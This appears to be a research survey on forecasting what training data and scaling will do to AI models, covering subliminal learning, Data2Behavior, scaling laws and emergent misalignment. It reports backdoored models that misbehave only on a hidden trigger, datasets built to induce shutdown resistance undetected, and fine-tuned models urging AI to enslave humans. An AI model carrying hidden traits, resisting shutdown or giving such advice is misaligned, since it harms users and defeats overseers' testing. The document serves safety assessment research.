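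The effect also depended on the standing instructions. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, using Qwen's default instructions. When they tested it with the same instructions, it mentioned wolves in up to 50.4% of its answers, compared with 8.9% before training. Without the instructions, the same model did so in only 12.9%. They call the effect fragile, which is fair for the models they tested. But some of the clearest results depend on OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI does not publish the details of that service. An assessor who tests with the wrong instructions would also miss the trait. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that demonstrations usually rely on tens of thousands of examples.

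In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found a likely mechanism for subliminal learning. As a model processes text, each layer produces a set of numbers called *activations*. The teacher's instruction to love an animal shifts these by a roughly constant amount, and the student learns to reproduce much of this shift. The effect of adding the shift directly to the original model predicted fairly well which of 16 animal preferences would pass to a student, with a correlation of 0.75. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, like Nief and colleagues, saw subliminal learning only with low-rank fine-tuning.

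Hidden transfer does not always require a shared base model, though. Madl trained students to match a teacher's probabilities for each next word, but left the name of a favoured organisation or brand out of the training signal. The students still came to favour the name, giving it an average probability of 0.40, because related words carried the preference. This effect did not depend on shared starting weights. A developer therefore can't rule out every hidden transfer by taking data only from an unrelated model.

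### Data2Behavior

If reading the data is not enough, the model may help to show what training on them would do. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) use the name Data2Behavior for the task of predicting a dataset's unintended effects before fine-tuning on it. Their method has four steps.

1. Run each training example through the original model and record the activations at the last word fragment.
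2. Average these over the dataset, separately for each layer.
3. Ask the original model test questions, such as "What is your favourite animal?", and add the average, multiplied by a factor α, to its activations while it answers.
4. Count how often the answers show the behaviour in question, and compare this with the rate when nothing is added.

At each layer, the third step is

new activation = activation + α × dataset average

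The method is fast because it doesn't change the model's weights. On Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, checking a dataset with a hidden preference for pandas took 449 seconds of computing, compared with 2,519 seconds for fine-tuning and testing the model.

Wang and colleagues tried it on four datasets with hidden preferences. Keyword lists detected nothing in any of them, and neither did GPT-4o, although the researchers had explained subliminal learning to it and described the bias it should look for. These are the results for Qwen3-14B, as the percentage of answers that mention the favoured subject:

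| Hidden preference | Before training | Predicted | After training | Predicted change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 | +12.4 | +16.6 |
| United Kingdom | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 | +7.6 | +5.8 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 | +12.6 | +89.0 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 | +7.2 | −72.4 |

Wang and colleagues say the method reliably captures the direction and magnitude of the bias. The table supports this for pandas and the United Kingdom. For Reagan, the method predicted the right direction but only about a seventh of the change. For New York, it predicted that the preference would rise, but the preference almost vanished.

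The predicted changes are also very similar. An assessor who saw only the forecasts would have rated the panda and Reagan datasets as about equally risky, at 12.4 and 12.6 points, but one shifted the model by 17 points and the other by 89. The method detected a signal that keyword lists and GPT-4o had missed, though on these figures it did not measure how strong the signal was.

Fine-tuning on ordinary data, with no hidden preference, also reduced mentions of New York, to 0.8%, which partly explains the New York result. The fall probably came from something about fine-tuning in general, which a method that never changes the weights has no obvious way to detect. The biased model mentioned New York slightly more often than the model trained on ordinary data, at 3.4%. Wang and colleagues call the New York result an anomaly and leave it for later work.

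The choice of α is a bigger problem. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and took the best result as the prediction. They write in their appendix that they looked for the largest value at which the model still wrote coherently and showed the behaviour most strongly. At α = 0 the model is unchanged, so anyone who picks the strongest result in this range can never predict a fall in the behaviour. The choice also affects the size of the forecast. In one test on the Reagan data, the predicted rate was 15.6% at α = 1, 17.6% at α = 2 and zero at α = 3, where the model's text broke down. An assessor would have to fix the rule for choosing α on other datasets before making a real forecast.

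In one of the safety tests, the shift may have come partly from disturbing the model, regardless of direction. The model gave unsafe answers to hostile prompts 40.75% of the time before training on harmless instructions about safety topics, and 41.85% of the time after. Adding the dataset average at α = 2 raised the rate to 47.25%, but subtracting it at α = −2 also raised it, to 48.00%. With a second set of instructions that avoided safety topics, only adding the average raised the rate, to 52.10%, compared with 44.85% after actual training.

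The hidden-preference datasets were also unusually easy to check, because every example came from a biased teacher. Wang and colleagues could detect the Reagan preference from as few as four examples, and they acknowledge that a mixture of biased and normal data would be harder. If only one example in 100 came from the biased teacher, that teacher's contribution to the average would be a hundred times smaller. Someone also still has to choose the test questions, and a developer who did not think to ask about presidents would not have found the preference for Reagan.

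### Later attempts at prediction

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested prediction on a much larger scale in *Alignment Forecasting*, with over 5,000 questions about 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and flattery. Each question asks whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will noticeably increase a given failure. In their method, a language model searches the dataset for corrupting patterns and rates how strongly they push towards that failure and towards misbehaviour in general. A simple statistical formula combines the two ratings with how often the failure has appeared in earlier experiments and how often the model shows it before fine-tuning.

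Chen and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the chance that the method gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen case where the failure appeared than to one where it did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Leading language models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when they only read 100 examples and gave a probability. The combined method scored 0.801 on models and datasets that were not used to fit the formula. It doesn't need access to the model's activations, so it works on commercial models where Wang and colleagues' method can't be used.

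The researchers then used the forecasts to remove suspicious examples from UltraChat, a real post-training dataset that had already passed OpenAI's filter. On multiple-choice tests, models trained on the cleaned data generally showed less misalignment than models trained on data cleaned in other ways. In simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, the advantage was too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers had trained the formula on multiple-choice results, so it may predict behaviour in conversation less well.

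These checks all depend on the data containing patterns that a reader can recognise. Ye and colleagues set out to produce datasets without such patterns. They had a program write and revise datasets of about 150 examples, fine-tune a small Qwen model on each, and keep those that caused a chosen behaviour. The search also favoured datasets that looked natural and whose effect other language models failed to guess. It yielded 6,575 datasets for eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown and recommending self-harm. The increases in these behaviours were often modest, and some did not recur when the researchers trained again on the same data.

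Ye and colleagues then asked machine-learning researchers to read some of the datasets and pick a behaviour that each one would cause. The 21 who passed an attention check were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86% of the time, but this overstates its skill, because when it missed the behaviour that a dataset was built to cause, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which happened to be a side effect of two-thirds of the datasets. It named the intended behaviour in 57% of cases, compared with 21% for the human researchers and 12.5% for guessing.

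Most of these side effects carried over to other models, so they are not subliminal learning in the narrow sense. Of the 6,575 datasets, 72% had the intended effect on all five other models that Ye and colleagues tried, including some from a different developer. This suggests that much of the effect lies in the data rather than in one model's weights, which is encouraging for prediction. But the effects of datasets that had fooled every language model in the study carried over less often, 53% of the time.

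Some methods work well for one question but badly for a closely related one. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found that measurements on a model before fine-tuning predicted which test questions its answers would shift on, with a correlation of about 0.8, but not which dataset would cause the shift, which is what somebody choosing between datasets needs to know. Madl compared the direction of a student's first training step with the direction in which the teacher had moved. This predicted the amount of hidden transfer almost perfectly in a small digit classifier, but it did not give a reliable warning in language models, where Madl cautions that a low score could give false assurance.

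### How much a clean result lowers the risk

Chen and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how much a clean result lowers the probability of the failure. In their test, the failure appeared in about 22% of cases, and their method classified 69.7% of a balanced set correctly. If the method is equally accurate on cases with and without the failure, then out of 1,000 cases it will flag 153 of the 220 with the failure and miss 67. It will clear 544 of the 780 without the failure and raise 236 false alarms. Of the 611 cases it clears, 67 have the failure, so a clean result halves the probability from 22% to 11%. Of the 389 it flags, only 39% have the failure.

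Halving a probability by reading a dataset is useful but far from an assurance of safety. The 22% comes from a benchmark that included many deliberately harmful datasets, so a developer's starting figure could be very different. These percentages also apply only to failures that somebody has named in advance.

A clean check can show that a filter with known error rates removed most of the documents of a given kind, or that a particular forecast found no increase in a particular behaviour, but it can't show that the trained model will be safe. Keyword lists and language-model screening are weak evidence of safety, since both found nothing in the four datasets that Wang and colleagues tested, including the one that raised a model's preference for Reagan from 9% to 98%.

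The source of the data deserves as much attention as its content. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests recording which model generated each dataset and testing that model directly for unwanted traits. This would have caught the owl-loving teacher at once, but it works less well when the tester does not know what to look for. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for that case. A suspect teacher generates data for several unrelated tasks, and the tester trains a separate student on each and looks for the change in weights that all the students share. Exaggerating that change makes a student bring up the hidden trait in answers to unrelated questions. The method has recovered animal preferences that nobody specified in advance, but it requires training several students first.

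## Forecasting a larger model from smaller ones

After checking the training data, a developer can train a few small models on it before paying for the large one. Small models cost little, and their results follow regular patterns, called *scaling laws*, that often extend to larger models. These laws predict a model's average error well but particular abilities much less well, and they don't cover tendencies such as dishonesty.

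### The curve for average error

The best-established scaling laws concern loss on held-out text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigns to "chocolate". A probability of 0.2 gives a loss of 1.61, and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69. The average over the held-out text is the model's loss, also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity.

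In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues, at the AI company DeepMind, published a widely used formula for it:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / T^β

N is the number of weights, and T is the number of *tokens*, the words and word fragments in the training text. Even a perfect model would have a loss of E, because people can continue the same sentence in many ways. The second term is the penalty for a network that is too small, and the third is the penalty for too little text. A developer trains a range of small models, finds the constants that fit them best, and then puts in the N and T planned for the large model. Hoffmann and colleagues' constants were E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, which give these losses:

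| Weights (N) | Tokens (T) | Loss | Loss above the floor E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.58 | 0.89 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 2.13 | 0.44 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.91 | 0.22 |

Training takes roughly 6 × N × T arithmetic operations, so each row needs 100 times as much computation as the row above, and its loss above the floor is half as large. A loss of 2.58 means that the model typically assigned a probability of about 8% to the token that came next, and a loss of 1.91 means about 15%.

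The formula doesn't describe what the model can do. A developer who knew in advance that the largest model would reach a loss of 1.91 still wouldn't know whether it could break into a computer network. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, reproduces a comment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would go with which loss. This is slightly overstated, since researchers have had some success with individual tasks. But loss alone isn't enough to predict capabilities. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites earlier work in which models with nearly identical losses performed substantially differently on tasks.

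The formula is even less useful for predicting a model's tendencies. *Alignment Pretraining* found that models of the same size behaved much better when trained on extra text about well-behaved AI. The formula's only inputs are the size of the network and the amount of text, so it can't predict an effect that depends on what the text is about.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

If abilities improved as smoothly as loss, an assessor could plot them for small models and extend the line to larger ones. In 2022, Wei and colleagues reported many abilities that did not improve this smoothly, and called them emergent because only the larger models had them. On short arithmetic problems, for example, the smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero, and the score rose sharply at 13 billion weights. If dangerous abilities appeared in the same way, assessors could not predict them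 from tests on small models.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring creates most of these jumps. They found that the jumps appeared mainly under all-or-nothing scores, which give no credit for nearly right answers. When they rescored the arithmetic by how close each answer was to the correct one, the improvement was smooth.

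A simple calculation shows how this happens. Suppose a task needs 20 correct steps in a row, and each step succeeds or fails independently. The chance of completing the task is the chance of getting one step right, raised to the power of 20:

| Success at each step | Success at the whole task |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 82% |

The per-step error rate falls steadily, halving from the first row to the second and again from the second to the third. Over the same two improvements, success at the whole task rises from about 1 in 87 to more than 1 in 3. A small test can miss the start of this rise. With 50 attempts, a model in the first row has a 56% chance of scoring zero, and if that happened the tester would probably report that it lacked the ability.

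This makes Schaeffer and colleagues' reply useful in practice. An assessor who had scored the individual steps in the first two models would have seen the error rate fall from 20% to 10%. Assuming it would halve again to 5%, the assessor could have forecast a 36% success rate on the whole task before anyone trained the next model.

But harm may depend on the whole task succeeding. An intruder who gets 19 of 20 steps right has not broken into the network. At a success rate of roughly 1%, the intruder needs about 87 attempts on average, and each attempt could alert the defenders. At 82%, one or two attempts are enough. The success rate for the whole task matters to the defenders, and it jumps even if the success rate for each step rises smoothly. The jump is sharper for longer tasks. With 100 steps, the whole task succeeds 0.6% of the time when each step works 95% of the time, and 37% of the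 time when each works 99% of the time. The smooth curve helps an assessor only if they knew which steps to measure and had measured them.

The calculation also assumes that one mistake ruins the attempt. If a model gets 90% of steps right but then corrects half of its mistakes, it does as well as a model that gets 95% right, and its success rate on the whole task rises from 12% to 36%. A developer may achieve this by training the model further or giving it more time to check its work, without making it larger.

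Some jumps in ability also remain when the scoring changes, and chance can decide whether they happen, as in the experiments where the random seed determined whether a model learned a task at all. Averaged over many seeds, the ability may appear to grow gradually with model size, but a developer who trains one large model gets a model that either learned the task or didn't.

Schaeffer and colleagues were right that many reported jumps in ability came from how the tests were scored. This matters for understanding how networks learn, but it is less reassuring to someone assessing a model's risk.

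### Forecasting scores on particular tasks

Developers usually forecast a large model's task score in two stages. They first predict the model's loss from the computing power used to train it, then predict the score from that loss, using the relation between loss and score in smaller models. Most of the difficulties arise in the second stage.

One reason is that the loss on the correct answer depends only on that answer's probability, while the score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a multiple-choice question a probability of 0.3. It gets the question right if every wrong answer has a lower probability, but wrong if one of them has 0.4. The loss on the correct answer is the same in both cases.

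In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined the results of an earlier study that had tested models of several sizes on 46 tasks. Only 18 of the tasks, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped, varied too much to show a clear pattern, or showed no trend. The tasks came from well-known benchmarks, so these irregular results are not limited to unusual tasks.

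The trends also depended on details of the experiment that an assessor might consider minor. On CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage, models trained on one text collection appeared to improve faster than models trained on another. The order reversed when the researchers measured loss on computer code instead of web text. They also compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used, and found different trends on three. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, followed a clean curve in one group's models and an irregular one in the other's. The groups had set up the test differently, including the number of answer choices.

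Lourie and colleagues conclude that a developer has to show that scaling is predictable for each task before relying on it. They also note that neural networks were once notoriously difficult to train, and that better methods may make these forecasts routine too. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) also describes task forecasts as much noisier than loss forecasts, but cites work in which accuracy often followed a simple curve under controlled conditions. A developer with a consistent series of its own models is closer to those conditions than an outsider comparing models from different companies.

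*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed formula with a small neural network trained on the histories of many earlier models. The network predicts a model's later scores from its past scores and its losses on individual tokens. Its average error across 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve, and it also worked on model families that were not in its training data.

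An average error of two points is good enough for planning, but it can hide a large error on the one task that matters for risk. If a forecaster predicts 65 scores perfectly and misses a rise from 1% to 12% on the 66th, the average error is only 0.17 points. Most of this research also uses fairly easy tests. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, earlier methods had not been tried on hard reasoning tasks such as graduate-level science and olympiad programming, which are closer to the abilities that worry assessors.

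### When the trend itself moves

All of these methods assume that the next model will continue the pattern of earlier ones. In November 2026, OpenAI published figures that show how quickly a pattern can change. They appear in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), in which OpenAI's chief scientist argues that developers should use pretraining loss as a shared measure of progress. The data covers 13 OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on a fixed set of held-out code from the company's own software.

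Two days later Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the record for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. Over nine months, the old trend would have raised the typical probability of the correct next token by about 1.7%, and the new one raises it by about 12%.

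The exact size of the change is less certain. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish news site Techkoll, gives METR's later range as four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. Don't Worry About the Vase adds that the held-out set is small and that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Anthropic has since published its own record. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. The two companies used different text, so the numbers are not directly comparable.

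A trend over time can break even if the scaling law holds, because the law relates loss to computing power and data, not to date. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) proposes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem around March 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research at once. On this account, anyone who extrapolated from release dates would have missed the jump even if the law held throughout. Raschka would like to see the same chart with computing power on the horizontal axis, which would help to show whether the law itself failed.

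Better methods can also move the curve. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computing power needed to reach the same performance on ten fairly easy benchmarks by a factor of 12.0, and better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, an assessor using a curve from 2019 would overestimate the computing power needed in 2025 by a factor of about 44.

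Small experiments may not reveal how much an improvement will help a larger model. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes improvements that do little in small models and much more in large ones. In his invented example, a new design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at a small scale and 4 times as efficient with 100,000 times the computing power. A developer who tested the design only at the small scale would expect little benefit from it.

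Loss can also stay nearly constant while abilities grow. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that OpenAI's pretraining loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Most of the company's progress in that period came from post-training, including the shift to models that reason at length before answering, so an assessor who tracked only loss would have missed most of it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Techkoll reports his finding that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly increased capability with almost no change in loss.

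The opposite mismatch appeared in 2026, when OpenAI's loss fell but, according to METR, neither its own capability index nor the one from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, showed a matching break. Techkoll reports that METR researchers suggest models also differ in how well they use long outputs, so scores can rise without much change in loss. This is a hypothesis, but it fits what happened between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

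Epoch AI has also looked for breaks in measures of capability. It found an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models, but none in an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual programming problems. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. The choice of test can therefore affect whether an assessor sees an acceleration.

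Scores on a single test can change even faster. Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems. In July 2025, when Tier 4 was new, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

If every problem were a chain of 20 equal steps, a score of 5% would mean an error on about 14% of steps, and a score of 97.6% an error on about 0.12%. The error rate per step would have fallen more than a hundredfold in 14 months. Real problems are not so uniform, but the calculation shows that the scoring accounts for only part of the rise and that even smooth progress can be very fast.

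### Using a forecast in a risk assessment

Developers can use a loss forecast to estimate how strong a model will be after pretraining, and Kaplan considers it an excellent research tool for this purpose. They can also use it to decide when to pause. As Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal, developers would agree on a series of thresholds, set partly by loss, and each company would stop at a threshold until it could understand and monitor its models well enough to continue.

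Models can improve without crossing such a limit. Ivanov estimates how much in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, using open-weight reasoning models. Among models with the same loss, scores on Epoch AI's capability index rose 52% as fast as among the best open-weight reasoning models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading commercial systems. If it does, a model released next year could be considerably more capable than one with the same loss that passed its safety tests this year, so the new model's developer can't reuse the old results.

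Forecasts of task scores are most useful for deciding what to prepare. If a model completes 12% of attempts at a simulated break-in and the developer's own curve gives a forecast of 36% for the next model, the developer should have safeguards ready before training ends. A forecast that the next model will *lack* an ability deserves much less weight. In the 20-step example, a model one entry below 12% in the table and two below 36% will most likely score zero out of 50, the same score as a model that will never learn the task.

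How far ahead a developer can forecast is better measured in computing power than in time. The developer can test its method by fitting it to the smaller models, predicting the results of its largest existing model and comparing the prediction with the actual results. Success over a tenfold increase in computing power is reasonable evidence for the next tenfold increase, provided the data and methods stay much the same, but it is weak evidence for a thousandfold increase. A new dataset or a new kind of post-training makes the old fit suspect, whatever the size of the model. For outsiders who have only release dates and public scores, OpenAI's record suggests updating a forecast with every major release, which in 2026 means every few months.

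The developer has to write down each forecast before training, with a range, and say what result would count as a miss, so that it can tell when a forecast has failed. It can then check the loss and the task scores at intervals during training. Suppose it forecast a score of 30% to 40% on the simulated break-in and the model reaches 60%. The relation behind the forecast has changed, so every other forecast that used it is in doubt, including any that predicted a low score on a more dangerous task. The developer should run those tests again, rather than widen the range for the one test that missed. A score well below the range also needs an explanation, because the tester may have set up the test badly.

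A test can't reveal this kind of failure once models score near its maximum. A model that scores 97.6% on Tier 4 has almost no room to exceed expectations, so the developer needs a harder test before it can make another useful forecast. Developers also can't extrapolate an ability that nobody has thought to test, because they have no results from smaller models.

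## Testing for behaviour that nobody expected

An evaluation scores a model's behaviour on inputs that people have chosen, using their definition of failure. It can therefore miss a behaviour that nobody thought of, even one that is common in use. The best-studied example of such behaviour is emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow fine-tuning.

Researchers discovered emergent misalignment partly by luck. The blog post *on emergent misalignment* quotes one of them, Jan Betley, on how it happened. For an earlier project, Betley's team had trained models to write insecure code and was studying whether the models could describe what they had learned. When the team also asked the models whether they were aligned with human values, the models rated themselves much lower, so the team checked whether the ratings were accurate.

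### From insecure code to harmful advice

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code. Every reply in the data was code with a security flaw and no explanation. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar requests. The researchers then repeatedly asked it eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. Some answers called for AI to enslave humans, and one suggested a hitman to a user who was tired of their husband. The rate of misaligned answers was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and almost zero for the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

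A company that had fine-tuned this model for coding would probably have tested its code and checked that it still refused harmful requests. The code test would have found the security flaws, but the refusal test would have found little, because the model usually still refused openly harmful requests and gave its harmful answers to harmless questions. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports that a standard test of compliance with harmful requests also gave no strong sign of a problem in a model fine-tuned on bad financial advice.

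The blog post quotes Owain Evans, one of Betley's co-authors, on a survey that the team ran before publishing. Researchers who did not know the results rated how surprising each outcome on a long list would be, with the real outcomes mixed in. They found the real results highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans. Evans's summary gives no figures, and calling an outcome surprising is not quite the same as failing to predict it. But the survey is better evidence of whether experts could have predicted the effect than the word of people who said after publication that they had expected it.

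### What the controls rule out

Betley and colleagues trained three kinds of control model to find out which part of the data mattered. One learned from secure code. Another learned from the same insecure code as the misaligned model, but with requests in which the user asked for insecure code, for example for a computer security class. The third learned to comply with harmful requests. None of them showed similar broad misalignment. The second control is the most informative because only the requests in its training data differed from the misaligned model's.

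The researchers also hid the effect by training a model to misbehave only when the user's message contained a particular trigger, such as a specific word. A tester who did not know the trigger would have found nothing unusual.

Training on data other than code also produced misalignment. For the "evil numbers" dataset, the researchers instructed GPT-4o to be evil and misaligned and had it continue 14,927 number sequences. Many of the numbers it produced had bad associations, such as 666 and 911. They then fine-tuned a fresh GPT-4o on the sequences without the instruction. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, while models trained on numbers from an ordinary or helpful GPT-4o gave almost none. Subliminal learning may have contributed, because GPT-4o both generated the numbers and was trained on them.

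How often the models misbehaved depended heavily on the format of the question. The evil-numbers model misbehaved most when the researchers put a list of numbers before each question and asked for a short comma-separated answer, as in the training data. Asking for answers inside a Python template raised the misalignment rate of every model trained on insecure code, including some that had shown no misalignment on plain questions and so would have passed a test that used only those.

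The timing of a test also matters. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, the tendency to write insecure code appeared before training step 40, but the broader misalignment only became detectable after step 40. A developer who tested an early version would have found the insecure code and missed the broader misalignment.

One popular idea was that the effect depends on safety training, which the fine-tuning reverses. To test this, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a base model, which has had pretraining but no post-training. The fine-tuned model answered every question with code, so they put the questions inside a request to complete a small web application. It then gave misaligned answers at a high rate if it had been trained on insecure code, but not if it had been trained on secure code. This is good evidence that the effect doesn't require safety training. The rates are harder to interpret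 because some answers, such as a script that makes a web page display "join my cult", count as both insecure code and misalignment.

Other groups soon produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested models of each kind on 168 questions from outside their training subject. The medical, financial and sports models gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time, so the effect is not confined to Betley's eight questions.

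Broad misalignment may still be uncommon in practice. In the Nature paper's published *Peer Review File*, a referee pointed out that a realistic dataset would contain only a small share of bad examples. Betley and colleagues agreed that the risk is low when developers curate their data carefully. They cited work in which broad misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the examples were insecure code, or at least 25% were bad medical advice.

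### Competing explanations

The most popular explanation is that a model learns many characters from its pretraining text, including villains, and that the fine-tuning strengthens a villainous one. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, describes a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" pattern pushed the original model towards misalignment. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues did similar experiments on four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). By adjusting single patterns, they could make an aligned model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, or bring a misaligned model back almost to normal. They traced the patterns to web pages about villains and domination.

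These experiments show that such patterns can control misbehaviour, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. However, *Alignment Pretraining* reports that neither adding pretraining text about well-behaved AI nor filtering protected against emergent misalignment. This may count against the idea that the villain comes from pretraining, since changing the pretraining text might then be expected to help. But the experiment varied only text about AI, and a model could also learn about villains from other text, such as novels.

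Betley and colleagues suggested that the model generalises from the intent behind the data. Someone who slips security flaws into code without saying so probably means harm, while someone who writes them for a class does not. This fits well with the second control, in which the user asks for the flawed code as teaching material. A referee objected that this request may simply be a strong harmless cue that overrides everything else, without the model inferring anything about intent.

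Harmless data is a bigger problem for this explanation. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, fine-tuned one copy of a small Llama model on unpopular tastes in art and music, and another on correct answers about animal waste and stool samples. Of the copies' coherent answers to Betley's questions, 5.88% and 4.52% respectively were misaligned, compared with the 4.01% another group had measured after training on deliberately misaligned code. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained models on chemistry answers people had posted on an online forum. Training on the most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, and training on the most upvoted answers caused it to a lesser degree. Some of what testers call emergent misalignment may therefore be ordinary damage from fine-tuning on unusual data, which can weaken a model's earlier safety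 training.

A network may also learn to be harmful in general more easily than to be harmful on one subject, because "give harmful advice" is a simpler rule than "give harmful advice about investments and good advice about everything else". Zhang and colleagues cite work by Soligo and colleagues that found the general solution more efficient and stable. The forum post *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* adds that the general solution consistently reached a lower loss. Zhang and colleagues looked for an exception by varying how the size of the training steps changed over time. They found no run that learned the risky financial advice equally well and stayed clearly better aligned on other subjects.

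Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the persona explanation and argue that misbehaviour spreads to questions that resemble the training data, as any learned behaviour would. They ran 822 questions through the original model and measured how far its activations for each question were from the average for the fine-tuning prompts. After fine-tuning, questions closer to that average tended to get more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Before fine-tuning it was −0.07.

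That relationship probably looks tighter than it is, because Li and colleagues plotted averages over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the network layer with the best correlation. Their experiment on format is more convincing. They rewrote datasets from advice into code, or from code into advice, without changing the content. For instance, a sentence expressing fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos became a Python function that returned that sentence. The misalignment rate fell by 52.5% on average.

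Li and colleagues also instructed models to play an evil character and found that distance from the training data made no difference to the models' behaviour. They conclude that emergent misalignment is not a change of persona. This conclusion seems too strong, because an instruction to be evil applies to every question, whereas fine-tuning could strengthen a character that appears mainly in contexts like the training data.

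None of these explanations is settled. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, point out that the evidence for each comes from a different mix of models, datasets and training methods, so nobody can test them against one another. More than one could also be partly true. Training might strengthen a villainous character because that is the easiest way to fit the data, and the character might appear most often on questions that resemble those in training.

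An assessor would search differently under each explanation. If a general persona is responsible, a few open-ended questions on any subject should reveal it. If Li and colleagues are right, the assessor should start with questions that resemble the fine-tuning data in form, then try less similar ones. Until the cause is known, it makes sense to do both.

### How to count a misaligned answer

A misalignment rate depends on several choices about what to count. In the usual method, a second language model gives each answer two scores from 0 to 100, one for alignment with human values and one for coherence. The tester discards answers that score below 50 for coherence and counts the rest as misaligned if they score below 30 for alignment.

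Gupta and colleagues took the answers from their model with unpopular tastes and scored the same answers in several ways. These are the resulting misalignment rates:

| Judge and method | Scores exactly at the cut-off count | They do not count |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, single score | 9.62% | 3.72% |
| GPT-4o mini, weighted average | 5.88% | 5.88% |
| GPT-5 mini, single score | 12.87% | 8.02% |

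The highest rate is more than three times the lowest, although the model and its answers were the same. For a model trained on bad legal advice, counting a score of exactly 30 as misaligned raised the rate from 26.87% to 42.00%, so many answers must have scored exactly 30.

The tester can avoid this by averaging all the scores the judge might have given, weighted by their probabilities, instead of taking the most likely score. If the judge gives a 60% probability to 30 and a 40% probability to 40, the average is 34, which is above the cut-off whichever rule the tester uses. This makes the result more stable, but it doesn't show which judge is right.

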